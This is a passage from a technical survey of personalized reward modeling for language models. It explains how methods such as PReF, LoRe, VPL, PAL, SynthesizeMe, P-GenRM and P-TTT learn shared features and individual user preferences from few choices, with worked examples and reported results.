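Recommender systems use the same idea. A film service has a huge, mostly blank table of users' film ratings, and fills in the blanks by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain all the ratings. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that this is harder with language models, where the items are answers and the list never ends. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible answers just two tokens long. So φ has to be a neural network that can score any answer to any prompt, including answers nobody has rated.

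### Learning the features from a table of choices

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second. Neither the features nor the user vectors are known in advance, so training learns both together.

Learning the weights and features together is harder than learning either one alone. A prediction depends on the product of a weight and a feature, so the best change to one depends on the current value of the other. For example, if every user's weights started at zero, changing the features would not change any prediction, so the features would receive no gradient. In general, training can get stuck in many poor solutions, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

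PReF finds a starting point with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for breaking a table into simple patterns. Here the table records each user's choice in each pair, with +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. In a table of four users and four pairs, the first two users might pick the first answer in pairs 1 and 2 and the second answer in pairs 3 and 4, while the other two users do the reverse. Multiplying one number per user (+1, +1, −1, −1) by one number per pair (+1, +1, −1, −1) then reproduces all sixteen entries. Real choices are less regular, so SVD returns a series of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each explains, and PReF keeps the top J. The user side of each pattern supplies the starting user vectors, and the pair side supplies the starting feature differences. A neural network then learns to produce those feature values from the text.

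SVD wrongly treats each 0 or 1 as a rough measurement of a probability. PReF therefore follows it with maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network and the user vectors together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

Even with perfect data, there is no single right answer. Take a user vector (2, 1) and an answer with features (3, 4), which gives a reward of 10. Double the first feature and halve its weight, and the reward is still 1 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 10. We could also replace the two features with their sum and their difference, 7 and −1. The weights 1.5 and 0.5 then give 10 again. If Λ is the matrix of user vectors and Φ the matrix of feature differences, then for any invertible matrix R,

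ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

Both sides predict the same choices for every user, so we can't tell from the choices which set of features is the real one. This doesn't harm predictions, but it lets the numbers drift to extreme values during training. PReF discourages this drift by subtracting a penalty of (ρ/2) × ‖λ‖² from the likelihood, where ‖λ‖ is the length of the user vector and ρ sets the penalty's strength.

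The penalty doesn't fully fix the scale, because training could keep shrinking the weights and enlarging the features to match. In practice, training starts with the scale split evenly between the two and stops after 500 to 1,000 steps. The penalty also can't favor one rotation of the features over another, because rotating them leaves the length of every user vector unchanged. Even so, results across ten training runs varied more without the penalty. They also varied much more without the SVD start, especially for new users.

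The table needs several people to have judged the same pair, which PRISM doesn't provide, so the researchers had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants from their survey profiles. They collected 50 judgments on each of 2,262 prompts, which filled about 3% of the table. With 40 choices from each new user, using more than six features improved accuracy little.

### Fitting a new user

Once training has fixed the features, a new user needs only a vector. Finding it is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the problem has a single best solution, so there are no poor ones to get stuck in. Each step moves the vector according to how surprising the user's choice was:

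new λ = old λ + step size × (outcome − predicted probability) × d

The outcome is 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if they rejected it. With the same conciseness and formality features and a step size of 1, a user about whom nothing is known starts at λ = (0, 0).

1. The first answer is one unit more concise than the second and equally formal, so d = (1, 0). The model predicts a 50% chance that the user picks it. They do, and the vector moves by (1 − 0.5) × (1, 0), to (0.5, 0).
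2. In the next pair the first answer is one unit more formal and equally concise, so d = (0, 1). The prediction is again 50%, since the formality weight is still zero. The user rejects this answer, and the vector moves by (0 − 0.5) × (0, 1), to (0.5, −0.5).
3. A third pair has d = (2, −1), meaning that the first answer is two units more concise and one unit less formal. The reward gap is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5, so the model predicts that the user will pick it 82% of the time.

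The user has never seen a pair like the third one, but the model can predict their choice on the assumption that their liking for conciseness and dislike of formality add up.

These are single steps, and a full fit repeats them until the vector settles. Without a penalty, a second pass over the same two choices moves the weights to about 0.88 and −0.88, and they keep growing without limit because larger weights always make two such choices more probable. With the penalty at ρ = 1, they settle at about 0.40 and −0.40.

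Because the penalty pulls the vector toward zero, the vector is zero before the user has answered anything, and every response gets the same reward. This assumes a new user has no preferences, which is a worse guess than assuming the average person's preferences. Pulling the vector toward the population's average instead would avoid this.

### Picking the next question

If a user will answer only ten or fifteen questions, it matters which ones they get. PReF chooses the pair on which the predicted reward gap is most uncertain. Let λ̂ be the current estimate and C the set of vectors still plausible given the user's answers. The uncertainty of a pair is

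U(d) = max over λ in C of |λ · d − λ̂ · d|

Searching the whole set is too slow, so PReF uses a larger set with a more convenient shape, for which

U(d) = constant × √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = ρI + Σ p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ

The sum runs over the questions already asked, I is the identity matrix, and p_s is the predicted probability that the user picks the first answer in question s. H measures how much the system has learned in each direction. A question adds the most to H when p_s is 0.5, and almost nothing when the model could already predict the answer.

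Suppose a user has answered ten questions on conciseness, each with d = (1, 0), and picked the concise answer five times. The conciseness weight is then zero, every p_s is 0.5, and each question adds 0.25 to H in the conciseness direction. With ρ = 1, H is 3.5 in that direction and 1 in the formality direction. Another conciseness question has an uncertainty of 1/√3.5, or 0.53, times the constant. A formality question has an uncertainty of 1 times the same constant, so PReF chooses the formality question. The constant comes from a bound that grows exponentially with the number of features, but it multiplies the uncertainty of every pair equally and doesn't affect which pair is chosen.

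PReF can find the direction of greatest uncertainty and have a language model write two answers that differ along that direction, so it doesn't have to search existing pairs. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen by uncertainty gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random.

### How well PReF works

The first test of PReF used seven traits, such as length, humor and politeness, each with two directions. Each of the 84 simulated users had two of these traits, each in one direction, and GPT-4o chose answers on their behalf. About a fifth of the users were held out as new ones. Predictions were scored on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect ranking gets 100%. PReF reached 77% after 5 choices from a new user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The latent-variable encoder of Poddar and colleagues, which turns a user's choices into a vector in one pass, scored 78%, 80% and 80%.

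On the augmented PRISM data, a language model judged whether a simulated participant would prefer the personalized answer to the ordinary one. PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10. Answers personalized with the instructions that the participant had written in the PRISM survey won 61.9% of the time. This comparison favors PReF, because its training data came from simulated participants of the same kind, so it had learned what such participants prefer.

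The test on real people is more informative. The 28 volunteers each gave 15 answers, although the paper's abstract puts the number at 10 per user. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing a default GPT-4o response and a personalized one, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalized response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%). The features came entirely from the 84 simulated users, so something learned from the simulation did carry over to people.

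Personalization may account for only part of the 67%. GPT-4o produced the personalized answers by revising the default one in many styles, and the system picked the revision with the highest predicted reward. Some revisions may have been better for everyone, and the study did not test this by showing volunteers revisions picked for someone else. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in technical fields. Some preferred the personalized answers almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

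### The same formula at DeepMind and Meta

Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same formula at about the same time and call it a reward-feature model. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, with one output per feature, and trained the model by gradient descent on the choices of 60 simulated raters. They then fitted a vector of 32 weights for each of 500 new simulated users.

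| Choices from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

A single reward model for everyone scored 63%. So a user who had made five choices or fewer was better off with the pooled model, and a sensible system would switch to the personal one only later. PReF did better than a pooled model with five choices, but it had fewer weights to fit: eight in the test with seven traits and six on PRISM. (The jump from 59% to 71% is oddly steep, and Barreto and colleagues don't explain it.)

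They also tested whether the features have to be learned from data that identifies the raters. They froze all of the pooled model except its last layer, then fitted a separate last layer for each new user from ten choices. This scored 63%, no better than the pooled model, and they concluded that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture the differences between people. Another possible explanation is that the last layer has 1,024 weights, far too many to learn from ten choices.

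LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), by Bose and colleagues, points toward the second explanation. It also starts from a frozen reward model that never distinguished between users, and which represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. LoRe uses the choices of identified users to learn a single linear map from those numbers to a handful of features, then fits only the weights on these features for each new user. With ten features and 1,000 users, this takes about 51,000 trainable numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the encoder of Poddar and colleagues. LoRe's good results suggest that a frozen model's representation can hold the needed information, and that the identified choices mainly help find it. The two groups used different models and data, so this isn't settled.

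LoRe also requires the weights in the user vector to be nonnegative and add up to one. A user who dislikes long answers can't have a negative weight on length, so LoRe needs a separate feature that rewards brevity. Barreto and colleagues, who let the weights take any value, note that LoRe's restriction makes the model slightly less expressive.

| Data | New users | Choices from each | One reward for all | LoRe |
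|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The first row is little evidence about real people, because PersonalLLM's simulated users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly. The Reddit annotators are real, but the six-point gain depends on how much data was used to learn the features. The figures in the table use 100 choices from each of 20 training annotators. With 150 choices from each, the single reward model rose to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%.

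The most impressive and surprising result comes from PRISM, where LoRe predicted new participants' choices exactly as well as those of participants whose data had shaped the features. It did so with only four choices from each new participant, which carry very little information. It would be good for another group to replicate this result before anyone relies on it.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether a large language model could do the same job by reading the user's past choices. With ten choices in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both predicted the next one about as well as a coin flip. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own idea of a good answer, which was no help because the simulated users cared about things like the share of adverbs. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

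### What the theory guarantees

Park and colleagues had already analyzed rewards of this form in 2024. Their main theorem concerns how much reward a user loses because the system learned their preferences from limited data instead of knowing them. With m users, n choices from each and k features, and leaving out constants, the loss is at most

C × √( k × S / (m × n) + (k + log(m/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. S measures how many meaningfully different combinations of features and user vectors training could have selected. C measures how well the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy would give, and it grows when that policy would write answers unlike any that people compared.

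The first term is mostly the error from learning the shared features. It shrinks as users join but doesn't reach zero, because each user adds k new unknowns. The second term is the error from learning one user's own weights, and only that user's choices reduce it. A nearly identical bound holds for a new user added after training.

Sharing features reduces the number of unknowns. Suppose each answer is a list of 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 users. Separate linear reward models for every user have about 4.1 million unknowns in total. With eight shared features, there are 4,096 × 8 unknowns for the features and 1,000 × 8 for the users' weights, which is about 41,000, or 1% as many.

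Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method loses at least a constant times C × √(k/n). Halving this lower limit takes four times as many choices from the user, and keeping it the same when the number of features doubles takes twice as many. A larger population can't replace the extra choices that more features require from the user. For linear features, the upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of √k.

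The guarantees assume that every user's true reward is a weighted sum of features the network can represent, and that the weights are not too large. Users must also be diverse enough that their weight vectors spread over all k directions. If nobody in the training data cares about formality, for example, their choices won't reflect it and the model can't learn it as a feature. Finally, the features must be unique except for rotation, and there must be enough data to estimate how they vary together.

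Their experiment is small and tests a different situation. They took the five busiest annotators in the Reddit summary data, each with 5,373 comparisons, and predicted further choices by the same five people. Personalized models beat a pooled one when the upper part of the language model was also trained. They did worse when the language model was frozen and only a final layer was trained. LoRe succeeded with a frozen model, but that model had already been trained to judge answers.

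### Where weighted sums fail

No weighting of the shared features can reproduce a reward that lies outside their span. If the features cover only length and tone, someone who cares most about metric units will get a poor fit however many questions they answer. This may have happened with PReF, whose researchers suggest that their small set of traits may have contained nothing that mattered to the volunteers who were nearly indifferent to its answers.

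A preference can also fall outside the span because it has the wrong shape. If the only feature is length, its weight can make a user prefer longer answers or shorter ones, but never medium ones. Adding the square of length as a second feature fixes this. A user whose ideal length is m has a reward of

−(length − m)² = 2m × length − length² − m²

The last term is the same for every answer and cancels when answers are compared, so the vector (2m, −1) describes this user exactly. A neural network can learn nonlinear features like this, but only if enough training users had tastes that required them.

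Preferences that change with context cause a different problem. Suppose a user prefers concise answers about code by a reward gap of 2, and detailed answers about health by the same gap. If half of the user's questions are about each, a single conciseness weight settles at zero, and the model gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. This is the 60/40 problem within one person. The features can depend on the prompt, so training could in principle produce separate features for conciseness in code and in health. Bose and colleagues point out that their formula includes an earlier model in which a user's ideal answer varies with the prompt. But splitting features by topic multiplies the number of weights that must be learned from each user's choices. It also doesn't help when the prompt leaves out the context, as when someone wants short answers because they are in a hurry.

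Learned features don't come with names, either, which is partly an advantage because people can choose between answers without being able to say what they like about them. To interpret the features PReF had learned, the researchers found the directions along which answers varied most, showed GPT-4 the answers at both ends of each, and asked it for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits the researchers had used to build the data. Data from real people comes with no such list of traits to check the labels against. And since any rotation of the features predicts the same choices, a different rotation could yield different labels. Users would have trouble spotting a mistake in their own vector, and a developer might not notice that one of the features rewards flattery. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-built features for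 agreed qualities such as safety and factuality, which would make at least those weights readable.

Finally, the length of a user vector can have several causes. Users with the vectors (1, −1) and (3, −3) rank every pair of answers the same way, but when d = (1, 0), the first picks the concise answer 73% of the time and the second 95%. The second user may care more, or may just click more carefully. More data can also lengthen the vector. With ρ at 1, one choice of a concise answer gives a weight of 0.40, and ten identical choices give 1.63, although the user's taste hasn't changed.

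Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so the accuracy figures above would not reveal an error of this kind, but the error would affect the policy. If the original model gives a concise and a detailed answer equal probability and β is 1, the first user gets the concise answer 73% of the time and the second 95%, perhaps only because the second has answered more questions. LoRe limits the problem by making the weights add up to one, so each user's reward gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the separate features. But this also means that LoRe can't represent a preference between two answers that is stronger than the largest of those gaps.

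## Inferring a user's reward from a few examples

PReF and LoRe learn their features from many users, then fit each new user's weights with a general-purpose statistical procedure. Other methods also train the fitting step. Developers split each existing user's choices into two parts and train a model to predict one part from the other. After enough training on enough users, the model can predict a new user's choices from the first few. The methods differ mainly in whether they turn those few choices into a vector, a set of weights, a written description or a change to the reward model itself.

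### From choices to a distribution over user vectors

In Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder reads a user's choices and a decoder scores answers for that user.

1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. For each preference pair, a small network combines the two embeddings and the record of which answer the user chose.
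3. An attention layer merges the results from all the pairs into a mean and a variance for each component of the user vector, written z.
4. To score a new answer, the decoder takes the answer's embedding and a vector z drawn from that distribution, and returns a reward.

The encoder returns a distribution instead of a single vector because a few choices usually fit several different sets of preferences. Training adjusts both parts together:

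maximize: average of log P(recorded choice, given z) − β × KL(encoder's distribution, standard distribution)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood, except that the rewards now depend on z. The second term penalizes the encoder for how far its distribution for a user lies from a standard one, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every component. (This β is separate from the one in policy training.) The penalty discourages the encoder from placing each training user far from the others, which would let it memorize them. It also keeps the vectors in a known region, so developers can later draw random vectors from the standard distribution and train a policy to serve the imaginary users they represent.

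Telling users apart lowers the prediction loss but raises the KL term. In the 60/40 population, knowing which camp a user belongs to lowers the average loss per choice from 0.682 to 0.365, a reduction of 0.32. Suppose z has one component and the encoder places the camps at +2 and −2, each with a variance of 1. The KL divergence is then 2²/2 = 2 for every user. With β at 1 and one choice to predict per user, separating the camps adds 2 to the KL term and lowers the prediction loss by at most 0.32, so training favors giving everyone the same distribution. With β at 0.01, the KL term adds only 0.02, so separating the camps is worthwhile.

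In the language tests, each simulated user answered two to eight questions from a fixed pool. With larger datasets, the encoder learned well only when each training choice appeared four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices. The researchers also simulated careless answers by reversing some choices in a user's history. VPL still predicted better than earlier methods with a quarter of the choices reversed. With half reversed, the history contained no information, and VPL did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

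Because the encoder's output includes a measure of uncertainty, the system can pick the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

The scale of VPL's raw rewards can vary greatly between users, just as the length of PReF's user vectors can. Suppose one user's rewards for three answers are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. If developers train one policy for both users, the second user's preferences have ten times the influence.

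Poddar and colleagues fix this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the answer would beat other answers from the data. In the example, the best answer now scores 0.81 for the first user and 1.00 for the second, the middle answer scores 0.50 for both, and the worst scores 0.19 and 0.00. The second user's range is now only 1.6 times as wide as the first user's.

The new score is a Borda count for a single person, so nobody can be outvoted, but it still depends on which alternatives are on the list. In a simulated maze where users wanted the agent to reach different goals, the rescaled rewards led to more successes than the raw ones. The language experiments trained only reward models, not a policy, so they don't show how much rescaling helps a chatbot.

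### When the user vector carries no information

VPL can fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the encoder often ends up returning the same distribution for every user, a failure known as posterior collapse. VPL then works like an ordinary reward model and no longer adapts to individual users.

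Collapse can happen because the decoder receives the whole prompt and answer, and can predict many choices without z. Early in training the vectors are mostly noise, so the decoder learns to ignore them. Telling users apart then no longer improves the likelihood term, and even a tiny penalty can pull every distribution to the standard one. Kim and Kim saw collapse with β as low as 0.0000003.

They diagnosed it by creating an opposite for each user, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Their simplest data had two types of simulated user, who disagreed only about whether descriptions of dogs or cats were better. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the swap reversed the sign of the encoder's mean and left the variance unchanged. This makes sense because the opposite user has opposite tastes and the evidence is equally strong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the swap changed neither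 the mean nor the variance, so the encoder gave a dog lover and a cat lover the same vector.

Their remedy trains the encoder to pass this test, by adding a penalty:

penalty = ½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swapped)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swapped))

Here μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η balances the two parts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the penalty is zero when swapping reverses the mean and preserves the direction of ℓ. Kim and Kim also added a network that allows more complicated distributions, and a decoder that can rely on z more for some users than for others.

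On data with four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every setting they tried and predicted about 57% of choices, the same as a single reward model. Their version never collapsed and predicted about 62%. But even when a model doesn't collapse, its vectors can carry little information about users' preferences. With two types of user, one VPL model in which 88% of the vector's components varied between users predicted 62.4% of choices, compared with 62.0% for a collapsed VPL model and 62.3% for a single reward model.

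### Mixing a few typical users

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different account of preference, the psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model. The model assumes that each user has an ideal answer in mind and prefers whichever of two answers is closer to it. *PAL* trains a network to place answers in a space where distance matches people's judgments. It also learns a handful of prototypes, which are the ideal points of imaginary typical users. A real user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

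Suppose one prototype wants answers of 100 words and another wants 500. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 200 words, which a single weight on length can't express, and so prefers 250 words to 100. No mixture of these prototypes gives an ideal below 100 words, so a user who wants 50 gets 100 at best.

In a second version of PAL, each prototype is a function that maps the prompt to an ideal point, so a user's tastes can change with the topic. This version is the earlier model that LoRe's formula covers.

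To add a user, the system keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only the user's weights. Before the user has made any choices, it can use the average weights of existing users. In simulations, models with more prototypes needed more comparisons from each new user, and with too little data per user, a model with several prototypes did worse than a model with one.

Extra prototypes barely changed PAL's accuracy on the Reddit summaries. For annotators in the training data, it predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the annotators followed a strict rubric and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. They report a similar problem in a large collection of image preferences, where different users who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. LoRe did report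 a gain on the Reddit data, so some individual differences evidently remained despite the rubric.

### Predicting from the examples directly

A system can also reread the user's examples for each prediction instead of using a user vector. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small transformer, separate from the language model, that reads a list of answers with a group's scores for them and predicts the group's scores for new answers. A group can be a country, a demographic category or one person.

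In each training round, the program picks a group, randomly divides its data into examples and targets, and adjusts the transformer to predict the targets. The transformer receives each answer as an embedding, which keeps the input short. Each embedding and its score go in as a single unit, and the transformer gets no information about the order of the examples, so rearranging a user's history doesn't change the predictions. Adding a user requires no further training.

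The tests used opinion surveys. For groups, the transformer received 15 or 20 examples, depending on the language model that supplied the embeddings. For individuals, the researchers took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, gave the transformer 12 of each person's answers and had it predict 18 more. The transformer was trained on 40% of these people and beat the alternatives on the other 60%.

One alternative was a separate reward model for each group, fitted to the same 15 or 20 examples. It did poorly, probably because it overfitted. Another was to put the examples in an ordinary language model's prompt, which made its predictions worse than giving it no examples. These models were from 2023, and survey questions have only a few possible answers, so neither result necessarily applies to long answers from current models. Still, the comparison suggests that a model may need training to use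 a list of preferences.

### Learning where to start

Meta-learning keeps the weighted sum of shared features and trains the starting point. PReF starts every user at zero. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead look for starting weights from which a few gradient steps lead to good predictions for almost anyone. They call the method Meta Reward Modeling. It has two nested loops:

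- Inner loop: start at the shared weights w₀ and take a few steps to reduce the loss on some of one user's choices. This gives the user's own weights.
- Outer loop: use those weights to predict the user's remaining choices, then change w₀ and the features so that the same few steps would have predicted them better.

The outer loop optimizes the predictions made after the inner steps, so it does more than find the average user. Suppose half the users in a population have a conciseness weight of +2 and half have −2, and each gets one step of size 1 after one choice. The starting weight should be 0. If a user picks an answer that is one unit more concise, the step moves the weight to 0.5, and the predicted reward gap on a similar pair is 0.5. That gap is too small. These users pick the answer they prefer 88% of the time, so the best prediction after one choice is a gap of about 1.3. The outer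 loop can produce this gap by scaling the conciseness feature by 1.6. The step then moves the weight to 0.8, and the predicted gap is 0.8 × 1.6, or about 1.3.

Only the weights change for a new user, which limits the overfitting that Cai and colleagues expect from training a user's parameters from scratch.

Weighting all users equally would favor starting points that suit common preferences, so the outer loop gives extra weight to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. This should help people with unusual tastes, but some of the extra weight presumably goes to people who chose carelessly, and no starting point can help predict their choices.

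### Profiles written in words

Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for users with only 5 to 15 preference pairs. It describes the user in plain English and works in three steps.

1. Guess reasons. A language model sees a prompt and two answers, reasons about which one the user might prefer, and makes a prediction. The program throws away the reasoning whenever the prediction is wrong. It repeats this ten times with different random subsets of the user's choices, and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts choices it has held out.
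2. Write a persona. The language model turns the surviving reasons into a short description of the user.
3. Pick examples. With the persona in the prompt, the program runs ten more trials to find the past choices that most help to predict the held-out ones.

Developers then put the persona and the examples into the prompt of any language model that acts as the judge. They don't need access to the judge's parameters, and one model can use a persona written by another.

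Testing reasons on held-out choices guards against plausible explanations that don't predict what the user will choose, but the test is weak when there are so few choices. Suppose a user has three held-out choices, and ten sets of reasons each predict them by independent coin flips. Although none of the sets has any predictive value, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

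The persona, the readable part of the profile, may also matter less than the examples. On the Chatbot Arena users, the largest judge correctly predicted 56.7% of choices with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, 62.0% with the examples alone and 62.0% with both. A smaller judge did slightly better with personas than with examples. The margins of error are about four points, so the ordering is uncertain, but there is little evidence here that the persona improves the largest judge's predictions.

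A fixed persona also can't easily describe someone who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones at home. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) train a reward model that writes a new persona for each prompt. The model infers what the user wants in that situation from their history and any stated wishes, writes a list of weighted criteria, and then scores each answer against them.

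Training has three stages. The model first imitates judgments written by OpenAI's o3, with bad ones filtered out. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for scoring the chosen answer higher. A judge model adds up to 0.5 points based on how well the trained model's criteria cover the user's explicit preferences. The trained model sees only a limited history in this stage, so it has to infer those preferences. Finally, it trains on increasingly difficult pairs. Rewarding good criteria improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from rewarding correct predictions.

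P-GenRM reduces the noise in its guesses by making several of them. It writes a number of separate judgments for the user and averages the scores. It also borrows from similar users, as recommender systems do. The researchers sort personas into 50 clusters, find the new user's cluster, and have the model judge the answers again on behalf of the user's nearest neighbors there. The final score is

average score from the user's own judgments + average score from the neighbors' judgments

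Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 72.7% with a single judgment to 75.9% with 16 judgments for the user and 8 for neighbors. It fell to 66.9% with 8 for neighbors and none for the user. With 16 of each, it was 72.6%. The formula gives the neighbors the same total weight however many there are, so the extra eight probably lowered accuracy because they resembled the user less.

### Swapping the labels

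Putting past choices in a prompt only works if the model uses the labels showing which answer the user chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training reward models to score answers to a new prompt after seeing four of a user's past preference pairs, with each answer labeled as chosen or rejected. The models were small, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion. The simulated users came from PersonalLLM and from the two-type and four-type data that Poddar and colleagues built.

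The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of the past pairs without changing the prompts or answers. A swap doesn't always imply a different preference on the new pair, so they checked each altered history against the rules that defined the simulated users. They kept a history only if at least one simulated user fit it and every user who fit it would prefer the opposite answer in the new pair. They also considered only cases that the model had got right before the swap.

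The flip rate is the share of altered histories that made the model change its prediction, averaged over cases. A model that always followed the labels would score 100%, and one that never used them would score 0%. The in-context models averaged 14%. In the other 86%, the model kept its prediction even though the altered history described someone who wanted the opposite answer.

The models did use the examples, however. On the two-type data, the Qwen model got 48% of its training cases right without examples and 97% with them, and the Llama model got 50% and nearly 100%. On new cases, both got only 52 to 53% right, so what they had learned to use in the examples was not the user's preferences.

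Wang and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions appeared in the history. This is plausible because each training case came with four pairs drawn from a pool of 100, which allows almost four million combinations for about 7,500 cases. Nearly every case therefore had a unique set of examples, and a model could memorize which set went with which answer without using the labels. What it memorized would not help with a new case.

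In both training and testing, the researchers added an instruction that explained the labels and asked the model to reward what the user had chosen. The Qwen model's flip rate rose from 7% to 9% on the two-type data and fell from 21% to 8% on the four-type data, where its accuracy fell too.

This is strong evidence that good results in training don't mean a model has learned to infer preferences, but weaker evidence about in-context learning in general. Models that score 52% on new cases have barely learned the task, so many of their correct predictions were luck, and we would expect a low flip rate. A much larger model might follow the labels well. The larger models that Barreto and colleagues tried also made poor use of past choices, but nobody tested them with swapped labels. The test takes little enough compute to run on any current model.

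### Writing choices into the model's weights

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, P-TTT, makes the label part of the arithmetic. It is a form of test-time training, in which a model changes some of its own parameters while in use. For each past pair, the program updates a matrix W inside the reward model:

new W = old W + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers that the network computes at the last token of an answer to summarize the prompt and the answer. The list v represents a direction that raises the reward, and η is the step size. The superscript T transposes the difference, so multiplying it by v gives a matrix. After processing all the pairs, the model scores new answers with the altered matrix and no longer needs the history in its prompt.

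In a simplified model with one such matrix, the effect on the reward of a new answer is

change in reward = constant × (sum of all the differences k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new

An answer gains reward if it resembles those the user chose and loses reward if it resembles those they rejected. Suppose k has two entries, conciseness and formality. The user chose an answer with k = (3, 1) over one with k = (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). With the constant at 0.5, a new answer with k = (2, 0) gains 2 and one with k = (0, 2) loses 1, so the history shifts the reward gap by 3 in favor of the concise answer. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels changes the difference to (−2, 1) and shifts the gap by 3 in favor of the formal answer.

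Wang and colleagues prove that this symmetry always holds in the one-matrix case when all the labels are swapped. The prediction may still stay the same, because it also depends on which answer the model favored before reading the history. If the model initially favored the formal answer by 1, the concise answer leads by 2 with the true labels and trails by 4 with the swapped ones. If it initially favored the concise answer by 4, that answer leads by 7 with the true labels and still leads by 1 with the swapped ones. In the label-swapping test, P-TTT's flip rate averaged 78%.

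The rule is almost the same as the first step of PReF's fit when the vector starts at zero. That step moves the vector by half the difference between the two answers' features. PReF's later steps get smaller as its predictions improve. P-TTT's steps don't depend on its predictions as it processes a history, so ten identical choices move the matrix ten times as far as one. P-TTT could therefore become overconfident about users with long, repetitive histories, and a test with four pairs per user can't show whether it does.

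The update needs no gradient computation when the system is in use, because the formula above is already the gradient step. During training, the rest of the model learns to use the altered matrix by predicting further choices from the same users. Replacing the update with one designed for predicting the next word reduced accuracy on the two-type data from 75% to 50%. P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the in-context models, because its prompts were shorter, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the reward model for each user.

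### Data, cost, readability and overfitting

| Method | Examples per user in tests | Work for each user | Readable profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 2 to 8 | One pass through the encoder | No |
| PAL | More with more prototypes | Fit one weight per prototype | Partly |
| Group Preference Optimization | 12 to 20 | One pass through a small transformer | No |
| Meta Reward Modeling | A few | A few steps on the weights | Partly |
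| SynthesizeMe | 5 to 15 | Up to about 200 model calls, once | Yes |
| P-GenRM | A sample of the history | Up to 24 written judgments per comparison in its best setup | Yes |
| P-TTT | 4 | One pass over the history | No |

The numbers in the second column are small partly because of how the methods were tested. In the two-type data, the same two types of user appear in training and testing, so a method only has to tell which type a user is. Four choices may be plenty for that but far too few for a real person. The low numbers also depend on having data from many other users, except for SynthesizeMe, which needs such data only to tune its instructions for writing personas.

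The amount of computing a method needs depends on when it does the work. SynthesizeMe's figure assumes ten pairs per user, with seven for guessing reasons and three held out, over twenty trials. This takes a lot of computing, but a system does it once and can reuse the profile. P-GenRM writes new judgments for every comparison, which requires a lot of computing if a policy needs millions of scores during training. P-TTT needs little computing or storage. In the one-matrix case, every update has the same v, so a system only has to store the sum of the differences for each user.

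Only the text profiles let users read and correct what the system has inferred about them. PAL's weights show which prototypes a user resembles, and Meta Reward Modeling's weights show which features matter to them, but someone still has to interpret the prototypes and features. A readable profile can still be misleading if the judge's scores depend mainly on the examples provided with it. Developers could test for this by reversing the preferences in the profile and checking whether the scores change.

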